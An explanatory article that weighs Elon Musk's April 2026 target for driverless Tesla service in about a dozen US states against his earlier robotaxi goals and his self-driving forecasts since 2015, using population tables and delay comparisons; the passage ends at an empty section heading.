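# Tesla's April 2026 robotaxi target and Elon Musk's earlier self-driving timelines

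## Tesla's robotaxi service and how it works

Robotaxi is the ride-hailing service of Tesla, the American electric-car maker run by Elon Musk. Customers order a ride in an app, and a Tesla arrives either with a company employee on board or empty. The word "robotaxi" also refers to any self-driving car that carries paying passengers. The American leader in that business is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. On an earnings call on 22 April 2026, Musk said he hoped to have driverless service in "a dozen or so states" by the end of the year (Alvarez, 2026). Nine months earlier, he had spoken of reaching half the US population by the end of 2025 (CTV News, 2026). Judging either statement requires a definition of a driverless ride, because Tesla has offered several quite different arrangements under its name.

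### Who watches the road

The usual scale for driving software comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the car industry. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where software can drive anywhere a competent person could. Nearly everything in Tesla's self-driving history involves Levels 2 and 4.

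At Level 2 the software steers, accelerates and brakes, while a human driver watches for hazards and takes over when the software can't handle a situation. SAE assumes in its definition that a Level 2 system will meet events it cannot recognise or respond to. At Level 4 the software does all the driving and also handles what SAE calls the fallback. If a part fails, or conditions go beyond what the system can manage, the software has to bring the car to a safe state without human help, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. Anyone inside is a passenger and does not need to watch the road or be ready to take over.

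A Level 4 system operates only within limits its maker sets on roads, weather, speed and location. For a robotaxi, the most visible limit is the service area, or geofence, which is the mapped zone where the service accepts trips. Expanding a robotaxi service largely means enlarging that zone or opening new ones. Validation is the testing a company uses to decide whether its software is safe enough for a given place.

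Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), the software Tesla sells to car owners, is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla (2025) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses passenger services, that the system does not make a car autonomous because the driver is still responsible for monitoring the road and stepping in. Tesla calls the software Unsupervised FSD when no human has that responsibility, and this version must be far more reliable. A system that makes one dangerous mistake every few thousand miles is useful when an alert driver can catch the mistake, but the same mistake can cause a crash when nobody is at the wheel. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk says first Tesla robotaxis in Austin will be a fleet*, called the step a significant leap in capability and noted that Tesla's executives gave few details of how they would achieve it.

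Electrek and Tesla disagree about whether a robotaxi is Level 4 when it carries a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who rides along to intervene if needed. Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxis are officially powered by human drivers as it launches ride-hailing* (2025) argued that a car with a monitor is supervised and therefore not Level 4. On this view, Tesla was running its consumer software with the supervisor in the front passenger seat instead of the driver's seat. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, its guidance for police and fire crews, describes the cars as having an "SAE Level 4 automated driving system".

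SAE International's standard supports Tesla's use of the Level 4 label. SAE assigns levels by what the maker designed the system to do, and calls it incorrect to class a Level 4 design as Level 2 simply because a test driver supervises it on the road. One car may also offer features at different levels using much the same hardware and software. But a system doesn't have to pass an SAE test before its maker can call it Level 4, so the label reflects Tesla's intent and is very little evidence of how well the car drives. Electrek's point still applies to the evidence for safety, though not to the label, because a trip with a monitor aboard, however smooth, cannot prove that the car could safely have driven without one. Better evidence comes from miles driven with no monitor or driver in the car, which Tesla calls unsupervised and Waymo calls rider-only.

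The levels also matter in law, since Texas defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5 operation, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires companies whose cars have automated driving systems to report crashes and can act to remove defective vehicles from the road. Tesla files these reports for its Austin robotaxis, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

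### Cameras and one network, or many sensors and a map

Tesla's cars rely on cameras. The video goes into a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and the network controls the steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers call this design end-to-end because one learned system handles everything from image to movement. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* repeated TechCrunch's description of the Austin launch as the first significant test of fully autonomous cars built this way. Musk defended the approach on the April 2025 earnings call, recorded in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), by comparing a Tesla's cameras and digital network to a human driver's eyes and biological network. He expected both to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

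Most of the examples come from Tesla's customers, whose cars supply driving data from all over the country. In April 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI software, said those customers would pass 10 billion miles on FSD within weeks, according to Alvarez. Waymo can learn only from its own fleet and has no data set of that size. Tesla also checks how the software performs across its customers' cars before expanding the robotaxi service.

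The network runs on a computer inside each car. Older cars have Hardware 3 and newer ones Hardware 4 (which Tesla also calls AI3 and AI4), each with its own cameras. The software has its own version numbers. V14 was current in the spring of 2026, and V15, a rewrite of the whole architecture, was due by early 2027.

Waymo's cars have cameras too, along with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with pulses of laser light. If one kind of sensor performs poorly, another may still detect the obstacle. The cars also carry detailed street maps that Waymo prepares in advance. The company maps each new city and tests there before opening the service to the public, which takes time. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) dated Waymo's first driverless rides, in the Phoenix area, to late 2018, and listed five more cities by January 2026, about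 seven years later: Austin, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Atlanta and Miami.

Musk claimed that Tesla could skip most of this work. Before the Austin launch he called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere", as quoted by CTV News, and on the April 2025 call he explained why. He said Waymo's approach depends on very expensive sensors and precise maps of particular neighbourhoods, and that when a neighbourhood changes "the car stops working". This is a competitor's description, and Waymo's cars also use their sensors to read the street as they drive, so an outdated map need not stop them. Tesla's network, Musk said, had learned to drive in general and did not need a special map of Austin. If it could carry passengers with no one else in the car in a few American cities, he said, "we can make it work anywhere in America", and likewise in China and Europe, "limited only by regulatory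 approvals".

If that is right, expansion ought to be fast. Tesla would need little new engineering to enter a city, because its existing software would already work there. Musk also said on the same call that the vast majority of the Teslas ever built could serve as robotaxis, so in principle the company could enlarge its fleet with a software update. He expected growth to follow an S-curve, slow at first and then very steep, and said that only the slope in the middle was hard to predict. Such expectations would lead Tesla to promise service to whole populations, whereas Waymo promises it city by city.

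The argument had weaknesses from the beginning, some of them in Musk's own remarks. On that call he said it was "increasingly obvious" that regional settings would have some value, particularly for snow, since a good driver from California is not immediately a good driver in a Manhattan blizzard. He regarded them as an optional improvement. The evidence offered for generality also came from a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise. According to the Rev transcript, Tesla's software team pointed to China, where FSD (Supervised) had adapted well to a very different style of driving after training on very little local data. That is impressive for a Level 2 system, but it does not show how often the software would have crashed in China without a driver, which is the figure that matters for a driverless service. A network can drive tolerably everywhere and still need checking in each place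 for rare junctions or road markings it can't handle.

The promise now covers fewer existing cars. Musk told investors in April 2026 that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for Unsupervised FSD, because it has an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, which is how fast the computer can move data in and out of memory. Owners of Hardware 3 cars would need a new computer and new cameras, or a newer car.

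### From Austin to Houston

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that day that rides cost a flat $4.20 and that the fleet had 10 or 12 cars, which Tesla staff also monitored remotely. The company chose its first riders, who appeared to be mostly social media influencers and Tesla supporters, according to Smart Cities Dive. They could travel between 6 a.m. and midnight within a limited part of the city, and bad weather could restrict the service further. The cars were Model Ys, SUVs that Tesla sells to the public, with added microphones for detecting sirens. A remote support team was available to help any car that got stuck or blocked traffic, much as Waymo's does.

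Each car also had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Mathews had reported in April that Musk had insisted since January that the service would have no safety drivers. This was technically true because the driver's seat was empty, but a Tesla employee was still there to step in. The launch was therefore a robotaxi pilot under SAE's definitions, but it fell short of what Musk had described.

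The Cybercab, a two-seat car that Tesla designed for its robotaxi service, has no steering wheel or pedals (Fortune, 2025). Tesla had only just started building it in April 2026, and Musk warned that production would be very slow at first.

Tesla offered a different kind of service in its second market, the San Francisco Bay Area. On 31 July 2025 Musk announced that people could hail a Tesla there, and the company published a service area that included San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Tesla had a California permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, but none of the permits it needed to charge for robotaxi rides. It could instead use an ordinary charter permit. A spokesperson for the state's utilities commission said Tesla could transport the public only with a human driver in a "non-autonomous vehicle", according to a Reuters report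 carried by Tuoi Tre News (2025).

In the Bay Area, an employee sits behind the wheel and uses FSD (Supervised), as any owner might. In an October 2025 filing with the regulator, Tesla reported more than 40,000 rides in the state and said that almost all of them had used the software "at some point", a phrase that does not specify how much of the driving the software did. Tesla (2025) added in a reply the following month that the app tells customers their ride will use a Level 2 system, and that California law does not count such cars as autonomous. By Tesla's own account, these are taxi rides with driver assistance, but customers book them through the Robotaxi app, which has made it easy to count the Bay Area as a second robotaxi city when it was not one.

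In Austin, Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside by December 2025. On 22 January 2026, Musk announced the first public rides without a safety monitor in the car. According to Bloomberg News, Elluswamy specified that "a few" cars in the fleet would run this way and that their share would grow over time. The Drive (2026) reported that other cars carrying safety monitors followed them at first. On the 28 January earnings call, Musk said that this had stopped, perhaps the day before. "We actually don't even have a chase car," he told investors, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q4 2025 Tesla Inc Earnings Call*.

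He also said that Tesla had 500 robotaxis across Austin and the Bay Area, and that Austin customers were randomly getting rides without a monitor. Fortune (2026) could not establish how many of these rides had taken place. The figure of 500 does not show the size of the driverless service, because it includes Bay Area cars with drivers at the wheel and Austin cars with monitors, as well as the few cars with neither.

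The service had expanded from Austin to Dallas and Houston by the April 2026 call. Elluswamy said the cars in those cities ran variants of version 14.3, the latest release of V14. Musk said three cities, all in Texas, had Unsupervised FSD.

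## The April 2026 target and the goals it replaced

On 22 April 2026, Musk set a new target of having driverless cars in "a dozen or so states" by the end of December. Tesla then had them in three cities in a single state, so it would have to add roughly eleven states in a little over eight months. Musk was answering a question shareholders had submitted in advance about Tesla's milestones for "unsupervised FSD and Robotaxi expansion beyond Austin this year".

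In Alvarez's transcript, Musk replied that he hoped "unsupervised FSD or Robotaxi" would reach "a dozen or so states" by year-end, and said "I don't know" before giving the number. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) has "a dozen states", but the difference hardly matters because in both versions Musk expressed a hope and said he was unsure of the number.

Musk sounded firmer later in the call, when a shareholder asked whether V14.3 was good enough for a large driverless service or whether Tesla would have to wait for V15. He said that Tesla would expand to, "like I said, probably a dozen states or more later this year". Earlier, he had expressed this only as a hope and had said "or so" rather than "or more". The earlier version is the better guide to the target because Musk gave it in direct reply to a question about milestones, whereas the later one was an aside in an answer about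 software.

Musk was apparently picturing a small service spread over many states. He said Tesla would hold off on "very large-scale" driverless service until it had finished further software improvements, but could operate in the dozen states in the meantime. "So kind of depends on what your definition of large scale is," he added.

### Which cars would count

The shareholders had asked about Unsupervised FSD *and* Robotaxi, but Musk answered about Unsupervised FSD *or* Robotaxi, which makes the target easier to meet. Unsupervised FSD could also run in customers' own cars. Under a literal reading, a state would count once Tesla let owners there stop watching the road, even if nobody in the state could hail a Robotaxi.

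Musk also estimated when private cars would get the software. "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter," he said, adding that Tesla would release the software gradually as it confirmed that each area was safe. The deadline for the dozen states is the end of the same quarter, so Tesla could reach that target by releasing the software to owners in several states, without opening a taxi service in any of them.

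Coverage of that kind would reach few people. Tesla's quarterly shareholder report, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), counts 1.28 million active FSD customers worldwide. Even if they all lived in the United States, they would be only about one in every 270 residents, and some own Hardware 3 cars, which cannot run the driverless version. A taxi service, by contrast, is open to anyone in the service area who has the app. On the January 2026 earnings call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, Musk described a way to combine the two, in which owners would add their cars to Tesla's fleet and withdraw them as Airbnb hosts do with their homes, but he gave no date for it.

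Musk said in April 2026 that revenue from Unsupervised FSD or Robotaxi would not be "super material this year" but would probably become material "in a significant way next year". In company accounts, revenue is material when it is large enough to affect an investor's judgement. Investors will have trouble checking this forecast because Tesla combines Robotaxi with service centres, used cars, paid charging and other businesses in a category that brought in $3.7 billion in the first quarter. Musk gave no date for a European robotaxi service, saying, "I actually don't know what the time frame for that is."

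### July 2025: half the population

The goal that people most often compare with the April target dates from the earnings call of 23 July 2025, where Musk stated it twice. According to Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025), he predicted that by the end of the year Tesla would offer autonomous rides to "probably half the population of the U.S.", and called this a goal subject to regulatory approval. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla sells off after Elon Musk scraps his 2025 sales growth target*, quotes the other version, in which Musk said "We'll technically be able to do it" and added that, assuming approvals, Tesla would probably be "addressing half the population of the U.S. by the end of the year".

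Musk hedged these statements in several ways. He made the service conditional on regulatory approval, but he put no condition on the claim that Tesla would be technically able to provide it. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, singled out the regulatory condition as important because approvals take time, according to Forrester's *Tesla's Q2 2025 Earnings* (2025). Slow approvals would excuse a company that had finished its software and was waiting for permits, but not one that still needed an employee in every car.

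Tesla still needed monitors in its robotaxis in July 2025. The Austin service was a month old, and Hetzner reported that about a dozen cars had covered 7,000 miles in 31 days, or about 20 miles per car per day. In its shareholder report, Tesla said only that it would remove the monitors "eventually". Musk promised on the call to be "very cautious" but also to enlarge the service areas and the fleet at a "hyper-exponential rate". Hetzner found both promises hard to reconcile with a deadline five months away.

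The goal also went well beyond the permissions that Musk listed. He said that Tesla was getting approval to expand into Arizona, Florida, Nevada and the San Francisco Bay Area. Even if Tesla had served every resident of those three states, Texas and all of California, it would have reached only 105 million people, or 31% of the US population, based on the US Census Bureau's estimates for July 2024. To reach half the population, or 170 million people, by the end of December, Tesla would also have needed to serve several more large states, none of them on Musk's list.

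It is less clear whether he meant rides with nobody from Tesla on board. The phrase "autonomous ride-hailing" suggests he did, but Elluswamy said on the same call that Tesla would launch a service with "a person in the driver's seat just to expedite" matters while it waited for approval. A generous reader could have counted such a service towards the goal, although California, where Tesla later launched it, classes the cars as non-autonomous.

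### October 2025: eight to ten metropolitan areas

Three months later, Musk gave a different goal for the same deadline. On the 22 October earnings call, he said he expected to operate Robotaxi in "about eight to 10 metro areas by the end of the year", depending on regulatory approvals (AlphaStreet, *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He expected the new areas to include some in Nevada, Florida and Arizona.

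Even if fully met, the reduced target would have covered little more than a quarter of the people in the July goal. The nine metropolitan areas Tesla later listed, a number within the range Musk gave, were Austin, Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and the San Francisco Bay Area. About 46 million people, or 13% of the US population, live in them, counting San Jose as part of the Bay Area and including every outlying suburb.

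Most of those places would not have had driverless cars either. Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed, asked whether Tesla would put staff in the cars when it entered new markets. Musk said it would, even if regulators did not require it, and suggested "maybe three months of safety driver in a new metro" before removing the driver. Only ten weeks of the year remained, so on that schedule no area that opened after the call could have become driverless before the deadline.

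The driverless part of the October goal was therefore confined to Austin, where Musk used "safety drivers" to mean the monitors in the passenger seat. He first said he expected none of them "in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year. In his next sentence, he expected none "at least in parts of Austin" within a few months. The two phrases could describe very different services, since a few cars in one district would satisfy the second.

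### January 2026: a quarter to half of the country

After 2025 ended, CleanTechnica's *Tesla Robotaxis Now Cover 50% of the USA* (2026), a critical article with a sarcastic headline, urged investors to press Musk about the July goal on his next call. On 28 January, Musk instead set a similar goal for the end of 2026. He said Tesla expected its fully autonomous vehicles to cover probably "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States" by then, depending on regulatory approval. Live notes by Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, record the same range.

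Musk added a second goal in case approvals came slowly. He said much would depend on whether Congress passed a law on autonomous vehicles that overrode state rules. Without one, Tesla would have to proceed state by state or city by city, but it still expected "to be in dozens of major cities by the end of the year". If "dozens" means at least two dozen, the goal is substantial. The 24 largest US metropolitan areas hold about 140 million people, or 41% of the population, so covering them fully would fall within the range he had given.

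In July Musk spoke of half the population, but his January range was a share of "the United States", and he didn't specify whether he meant people, states or land. The range would be 85 million to 170 million people, or about 12 to 25 states. The low end of the range in states is almost exactly the "dozen or so" that he gave in April.

Musk's forecast for the fleet was even bolder. He said "well over 500" cars were carrying paying customers in Austin and the Bay Area, and that the number would "probably double every month type of thing". Starting from even 500 cars at the end of January, eleven doublings would produce a fleet of slightly more than a million by the end of December. That is about 60% of the roughly 1.7 million vehicles Tesla built in the four quarters to March 2026. The forecast is best read as enthusiasm. Paid miles, a different measure, nearly doubled over the whole first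 quarter, according to Tesla's April report.

Tesla also published a far more specific plan on the day of the January call. A table in its shareholder report gave the status "1H 2026", meaning the first half of the year, for seven metropolitan areas: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. *Tesla Earnings*, a note from the investment research firm Morningstar, treated the plan as a highlight of the results and a sign that the software was progressing well through testing. This goal is the easiest to check of those between July 2025 and April 2026 because it includes both place names and a date.

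### The dates Tesla removed in April

In the April edition of that table, Tesla listed Dallas and Houston as "Ramping Unsupervised", having launched driverless rides in both cities that month. It listed the other five cities, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas, as "Preparations Underway" and no longer gave dates for them.

Tesla did not explain the change, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's robotaxi timeline just got a little fuzzier* (2026). Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, told the publication that he saw it as "more of a framing change" than a firm delay. He added that Tesla had not yet launched an autonomous service in any of the states concerned and that regulatory hurdles could delay the openings to the third quarter. Electrek's *Tesla seems to say Robotaxi launch will be pushed back in* (2026) took the new wording as a retreat, since only about two months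 of the first half remained.

Electrek's reading is more convincing. Tesla would have had little reason to delete the date if it still expected to open five markets by the end of June, and Goldstein's own third-quarter estimate amounts to a delay. But a delay of a few months would not by itself rule out the year-end target, because all five markets could open in the autumn and still count.

The harder problem for that target is that the table lists only five states: California, Texas, Arizona, Florida and Nevada. Tesla's entry for California is "Safety Driver", and Electrek noted that the company had not even applied for the permit it would need to run autonomous taxis there. That left four named states where Tesla might run a driverless taxi service in the near term. To meet the target, it would need eight more that it had not announced.

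Tesla may have had such places in mind. It changed the table's heading from "Planned Robotaxi Coverage" to "Announced Near-Term Planned Robotaxi Coverage", which Electrek took as a hint that more cities would follow. The report also mentions testing and permitting in "additional major U.S. metros", without naming them. Even so, on the day Musk spoke of a dozen states, Tesla withdrew its dates for three of the four states it had named.

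### How many people live in a dozen states

Musk defined the July 2025 goal by population and the April 2026 target by states. To compare them, the table below uses the Census Bureau's estimates for July 2024, when the country had 340 million residents. Another year or two of population growth would barely change the shares.

| Area | Residents (millions) | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve largest states | 202 | 59% |
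| Half the country, the July 2025 goal | 170 | 50% |
| Texas and Florida | 55 | 16% |
| Nine metropolitan areas on Tesla's list | 46 | 13% |
| Twelve smallest states | 13 | 4% |
| Cities of Austin, Dallas and Houston | 4.7 | 1.4% |

How many people Tesla could reach depends on which states it enters and how much of each it serves. The twelve most populous states, from California down to Virginia, hold well over half the US population, so serving everyone in them would exceed the July 2025 goal. The twelve least populous, which include Wyoming, Vermont and Alaska, hold 4%. Texas and Florida together have about four times as many residents as those twelve.

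When a robotaxi company enters a state, it serves only part of it at first. In April 2026 Tesla could count Texas, with its 31 million residents, as a state with driverless service. But Tesla accepts trips only inside mapped zones, which then covered parts of Austin, Dallas and Houston. Those three cities have 4.7 million residents, about 15% of the state, and fewer than that could use the service from home.

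Tesla could meet its target in full with zones that contain less than 1% of the US population. Suppose it opened one zone of 50 square miles in each of twelve states, and each zone had 4,000 residents per square mile, roughly the density of Dallas. Each zone would contain 200,000 people, and the twelve together would contain 2.4 million, or 0.7% of the population. Tesla would need about 850 zones of that size to cover half the population.

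Counting residents is an imperfect measure, because a zone that covers a city centre or an airport is also useful to many visitors and commuters who live outside it. But including them could not plausibly raise the share from 0.7% to 50%.

Musk's other remarks in April also suggest that he had a smaller rollout in mind. He did not want a very large driverless service before the software improvements were ready, and he expected little revenue in 2026. Neither would make sense if he had meant to serve most residents of a dozen big states. The April target therefore commits Tesla to reaching far fewer people than the July 2025 goal did, and it allows an extra year to reach them.

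The April target is stricter about human supervision than the earlier goals. It explicitly requires that no human be responsible for watching the road, whereas the July goal was ambiguous about employees in the cars and the October goal plainly allowed them. It also covers more states than the October goal, which Tesla could have met with the five on its list. Operating even a few driverless cars across twelve states would be a greater technical achievement than operating in ten metropolitan areas with a Tesla employee in every car.

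The January goal is easier to compare with the April target because it had the same deadline and Musk gave it only three months earlier. In January, he "expected" the service to reach a quarter to half of the country, and dozens of major cities even without federal help. In April, he "hoped" for a dozen or so states and gave no number of cities. A dozen states would be at the bottom of the January range if he meant a share of states, but far below it if he meant a share of the population and each state had only a small service zone.

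## Musk's self-driving timelines from 2015 to early 2025

Musk had been setting dates for self-driving Teslas for more than a decade before the 2025 and 2026 targets. In September 2013 he said the cars should be able to drive 90% of their miles themselves within three years. In October 2014 he described a car in which a person could fall asleep and wake up at the destination, and HuffPost UK reported that he expected it in 2023. A year later, as Tesla released its first driver-assistance system, Autopilot, he said full autonomy was about three years away, "maybe a bit sooner". By December 2015 he had cut that estimate to two years.

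The table below lists fourteen of the forecasts he made from then to April 2025, with the interview, call or event where he made each. Capability forecasts are about what the software can do, deployment forecasts about where people can use it, scale forecasts about how many cars will run it, and hardware forecasts about the machines. The delay runs from the deadline to the date Tesla delivered, or to early December 2026 if it has not. A driverless capability counts as delivered only when customers have it in their own cars and do not have to watch the road.

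| Date and occasion | Forecast | Kind | Deadline | Position at the deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015, interview with Fortune | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Capability | Dec 2017 | Driver assistance only | 9 years so far |
| Oct 2016, call with reporters | Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | Capability | Dec 2017 | No such drive | 9 years so far |
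| Apr 2017, TED conference | Sleeping at the wheel in "about two years" | Capability | Apr 2019 | Driver assistance only | 7½ years so far |
| Feb 2019, ARK Invest podcast | "feature complete" self-driving "this year" | Capability | Dec 2019 | Customers still steered on city streets | At least 3 years |
| Apr 2019, Tesla's Autonomy Day | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | Scale | Dec 2020 | No robotaxis | 6 years so far |
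| Jul 2020, Shanghai AI conference | "basic functionality for level five autonomy" | Capability | Dec 2020 | Driver assistance only | 6 years so far |
| Jan 2021, earnings call | Cars driving themselves more reliably than a human | Capability | Dec 2021 | Driver assistance only | 5 years so far |
| Aug 2022, energy conference in Norway | Self-driving in "wide release" in the US | Deployment | Dec 2022 | Released in November, with a driver supervising | None, if supervised software counts |
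| Jul 2023, Shanghai AI conference | Full self-driving at Level "four or five" | Capability | Dec 2023 | Driver assistance only | 3 years so far |
| Oct 2024, Cybercab unveiling | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | Deployment | Dec 2025 | Driverless tests in Austin, drivers in California | Texas 3 weeks, California 11 months so far |
| Oct 2024, Cybercab unveiling | Cybercab in production in 2026 | Hardware | Dec 2026 | Production began by April 2026 | None |
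| Jan 2025, earnings call | Paid unsupervised rides in Austin in June | Deployment | Jun 2025 | Rides began with a monitor in each car | 7 months |
| Apr 2025, earnings call | Sleeping in a Tesla in "many cities in the US" | Deployment | Dec 2025 | Owners still had to watch the road | 11 months so far |
| Apr 2025, earnings call | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Scale | Dec 2026 | Due within weeks, and out of reach | Not yet due |

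### The drive across America

The coast-to-coast drive was among the easiest of these forecasts to fulfil. In October 2016 Musk described a Tesla that would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, drop off its passengers and park itself, all without human help, even to charge. In April 2017 he still expected a cross-country drive that November or December. In February 2018, after that deadline had passed, he told investors that Tesla could probably do it in three months, or "six months at the outside". In January 2026 CleanTechnica complained that Tesla had still not achieved things Musk had predicted in 2016 for 2017.

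Tesla could have chosen the day, route and weather for this drive, and could have put an engineer behind the wheel to satisfy the law. The drive required no fleet or taxi permit, so regulation doesn't explain why Tesla missed the deadline. The software most likely could not yet drive some 2,800 miles without a mistake.

At the TED conference in 2017, Musk said the hard part was getting beyond 99.9% reliability, because nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed once in a thousand times. If that means one crash per thousand trips, a commuter making two trips a day would go about 16 months between crashes and would probably think the car drove superbly. To cut the rate to one in 100,000 trips, engineers would have to prevent 99 of every 100 remaining crashes, many of them caused by situations so rare that the company must drive enormous distances to encounter one. Software can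 seem nearly finished to a driver for years while this work goes on, which may be why Musk kept believing it was almost done.

### A million robotaxis, then "this year"

In February 2019 Musk said that Tesla's self-driving software would be "feature complete" by the end of the year, meaning that a car could find its owner in a car park and drive all the way to the destination "without an intervention". He said he was certain of this and that it was "not a question mark". Feature complete is a weaker claim than autonomous, since software can have every feature and still need a driver to correct it. Even so, Tesla did not give city-street driving to every North American customer who had paid for FSD until November 2022, nearly three years after the deadline, and those customers had to supervise it. The delay was longer if Musk meant that the car would reliably need no intervention.

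Two months after the podcast, at an event for investors called Autonomy Day, Musk predicted a million robotaxis. He said they might take "a year and three months" but would be on the road in 2020 "for sure", though not everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them. He reached a million by counting customers' cars, which Tesla would turn into robotaxis with a software update. The software did not arrive, so those cars did not become robotaxis. In January 2026, five years after the deadline, Musk put the Robotaxi fleet at "well over 500" cars, many of them with an employee on board.

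Every year from 2020 to 2023, Musk said Tesla would achieve full autonomy by the end of that year. In April 2020 he said robotaxi functionality was "still looking good for this year", and in July he said Tesla would have the basic functionality for Level 5, the highest level on the SAE scale, that year. In January 2021 he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. In April 2022 he thought Tesla would match or exceed human ability with cameras and neural networks that year, and in May 2023 he said it again looked as though Tesla would reach full autonomy that year.

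Musk often named regulators as the main uncertainty. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said officials would need at least another year after the technology was ready. In April 2020 he called regulatory approval "the big unknown". But Tesla's software remained at Level 2 throughout those years, so there was no finished product for regulators to delay.

### Which forecasts fared worst

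Musk's capability forecasts missed by the most years. The table has eight missed forecasts from 2015 to 2023, seven of them about capability. Their median delay is about six years, and most of those delays are still growing.

The scale forecasts were further from reality because they required several assumptions to hold at once. To have a million robotaxis, Tesla needed software that could drive without supervision, permission to use it, computers in customers' cars that could run it, and owners willing to lend those cars to strangers. Musk could have been right about three of these and still missed by a huge margin. The April 2025 forecast of "millions of Teslas" in the second half of 2026 relied on similar assumptions and is failing for much the same reason.

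Musk's deployment forecasts were the most accurate, particularly once he began to name places. His promise to launch in Austin in June 2025 covered only one city, and Tesla could meet the date by adding safety monitors, although the service was then no longer "unsupervised". Tesla could not make a similar compromise to meet his forecasts of "complete autonomy".

### Did the forecasts get better?

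The median time between Musk's forecasts and their deadlines in the table is 12.5 months. From 2015 to 2017 he typically allowed two years, but from 2020 to 2023 he typically allowed six months because he kept choosing the end of the current year. The median for the five forecasts since October 2024 is 15 months.

A shorter gap should mean that the goal was getting closer. The delays in the table can't be used to check this, because a forecast due in 2023 cannot yet be more than three years late, however bad it was. It is fairer to measure every forecast against the same end date. The most generous date is 22 January 2026, when Musk announced the first public rides in Austin without a monitor. Using it makes the early forecasts look better than they were, because a few cars in part of one city fall far short of "complete autonomy".

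The next table applies it to seven forecasts that driverless technology would be ready or in service. The table leaves out forecasts about the coast-to-coast drive, supervised features, Cybercab production and customers sleeping in their own cars. It also leaves out the forecast of millions of cars, which is not yet due.

| Forecast made | Months Musk allowed | Months until the first driverless rides | Time taken as a multiple of time allowed |
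|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | 24 | 121 | 5 |
| Apr 2019 | 20 | 81 | 4 |
| Jul 2020 | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| Jan 2021 | 11 | 60 | 5 |
| Jul 2023 | 6 | 31 | 5 |
| Oct 2024 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Jan 2025 | 5 | 12 | 2 |

Musk's self-driving forecasts were no more accurate in July 2023 than in December 2015. Tesla took about five times as long as he predicted in each case. His forecasts then improved abruptly. His October 2024 forecast for Texas was off by only three weeks, and his January 2025 forecast for Austin was off by about seven months.

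Part of that improvement is real, because Tesla did put empty cars on public roads, but part of it comes from Musk promising less. In 2015 he meant a car that could drive itself anywhere, whereas in January 2025 he meant a paid service in one city. The Texas figure also leaves out California, the other half of his October 2024 forecast. Two forecasts are too few to establish that his habit has changed. On the April 2025 call where he confirmed the Austin launch, he also predicted millions of autonomous cars and owners sleeping in theirs.

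Musk's 2014 forecast that people would be able to sleep in a self-driving Tesla by 2023 did better on this test than any forecast he made in the next nine years. Tesla needed only about a quarter more time than he had allowed. If he had kept to that date, his record would look optimistic but not outlandish.

### The dates Tesla kept

Tesla met some of Musk's deadlines. In October 2014 he said that a Tesla would probably handle 90% of a driver's miles the next year, and would handle motorway travel "for sure". The 90% estimate was too high, but Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, and it could steer on motorways.

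The Austin launch is the best-known success. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Musk planned to start unsupervised FSD there by June and expand to other American cities soon afterwards. In April, according to Mathews, he promised 10 to 20 Model Ys on the first day. The service opened on 22 June with 10 or 12 cars, so he was right about the month and the fleet size, but it used monitors and so was not unsupervised. Dallas and Houston followed ten months later, which was slower than "soon" suggested but ahead of the target Musk gave in April 2025 of operating in multiple cities by the second half of 2026.

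He kept a smaller promise the same month. Early in June 2025, he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the end of the production line to a customer's house for the first time on June 28. A Model Y drove about 15 miles from the Austin factory to its owner's apartment building with nobody inside and, Musk said, no remote help. Tesla had chosen the route, and it then switched the car back to FSD (Supervised) for the owner's own trips.

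Cybercab production also began on time, by April 2026, though Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed it as "Pilot Production", a stage short of the "Production" listed for the Model Y. When Musk gave the production date in October 2024, he interrupted himself to say "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames", then settled on 2026. This is one of the few times he seems to have allowed for his own optimism in the forecast itself. More often, he admitted he might be wrong but kept the early date. In July 2023, just after predicting that the software would be better than a human by December, he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

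These successes were all things Tesla can decide to do, such as opening a service, starting a production line or staging a delivery. If the software isn't ready, Tesla can still do them by adding a monitor, building slowly or choosing an easy route. It can't make its software stop making dangerous mistakes just by deciding to.

### The forecasts still open

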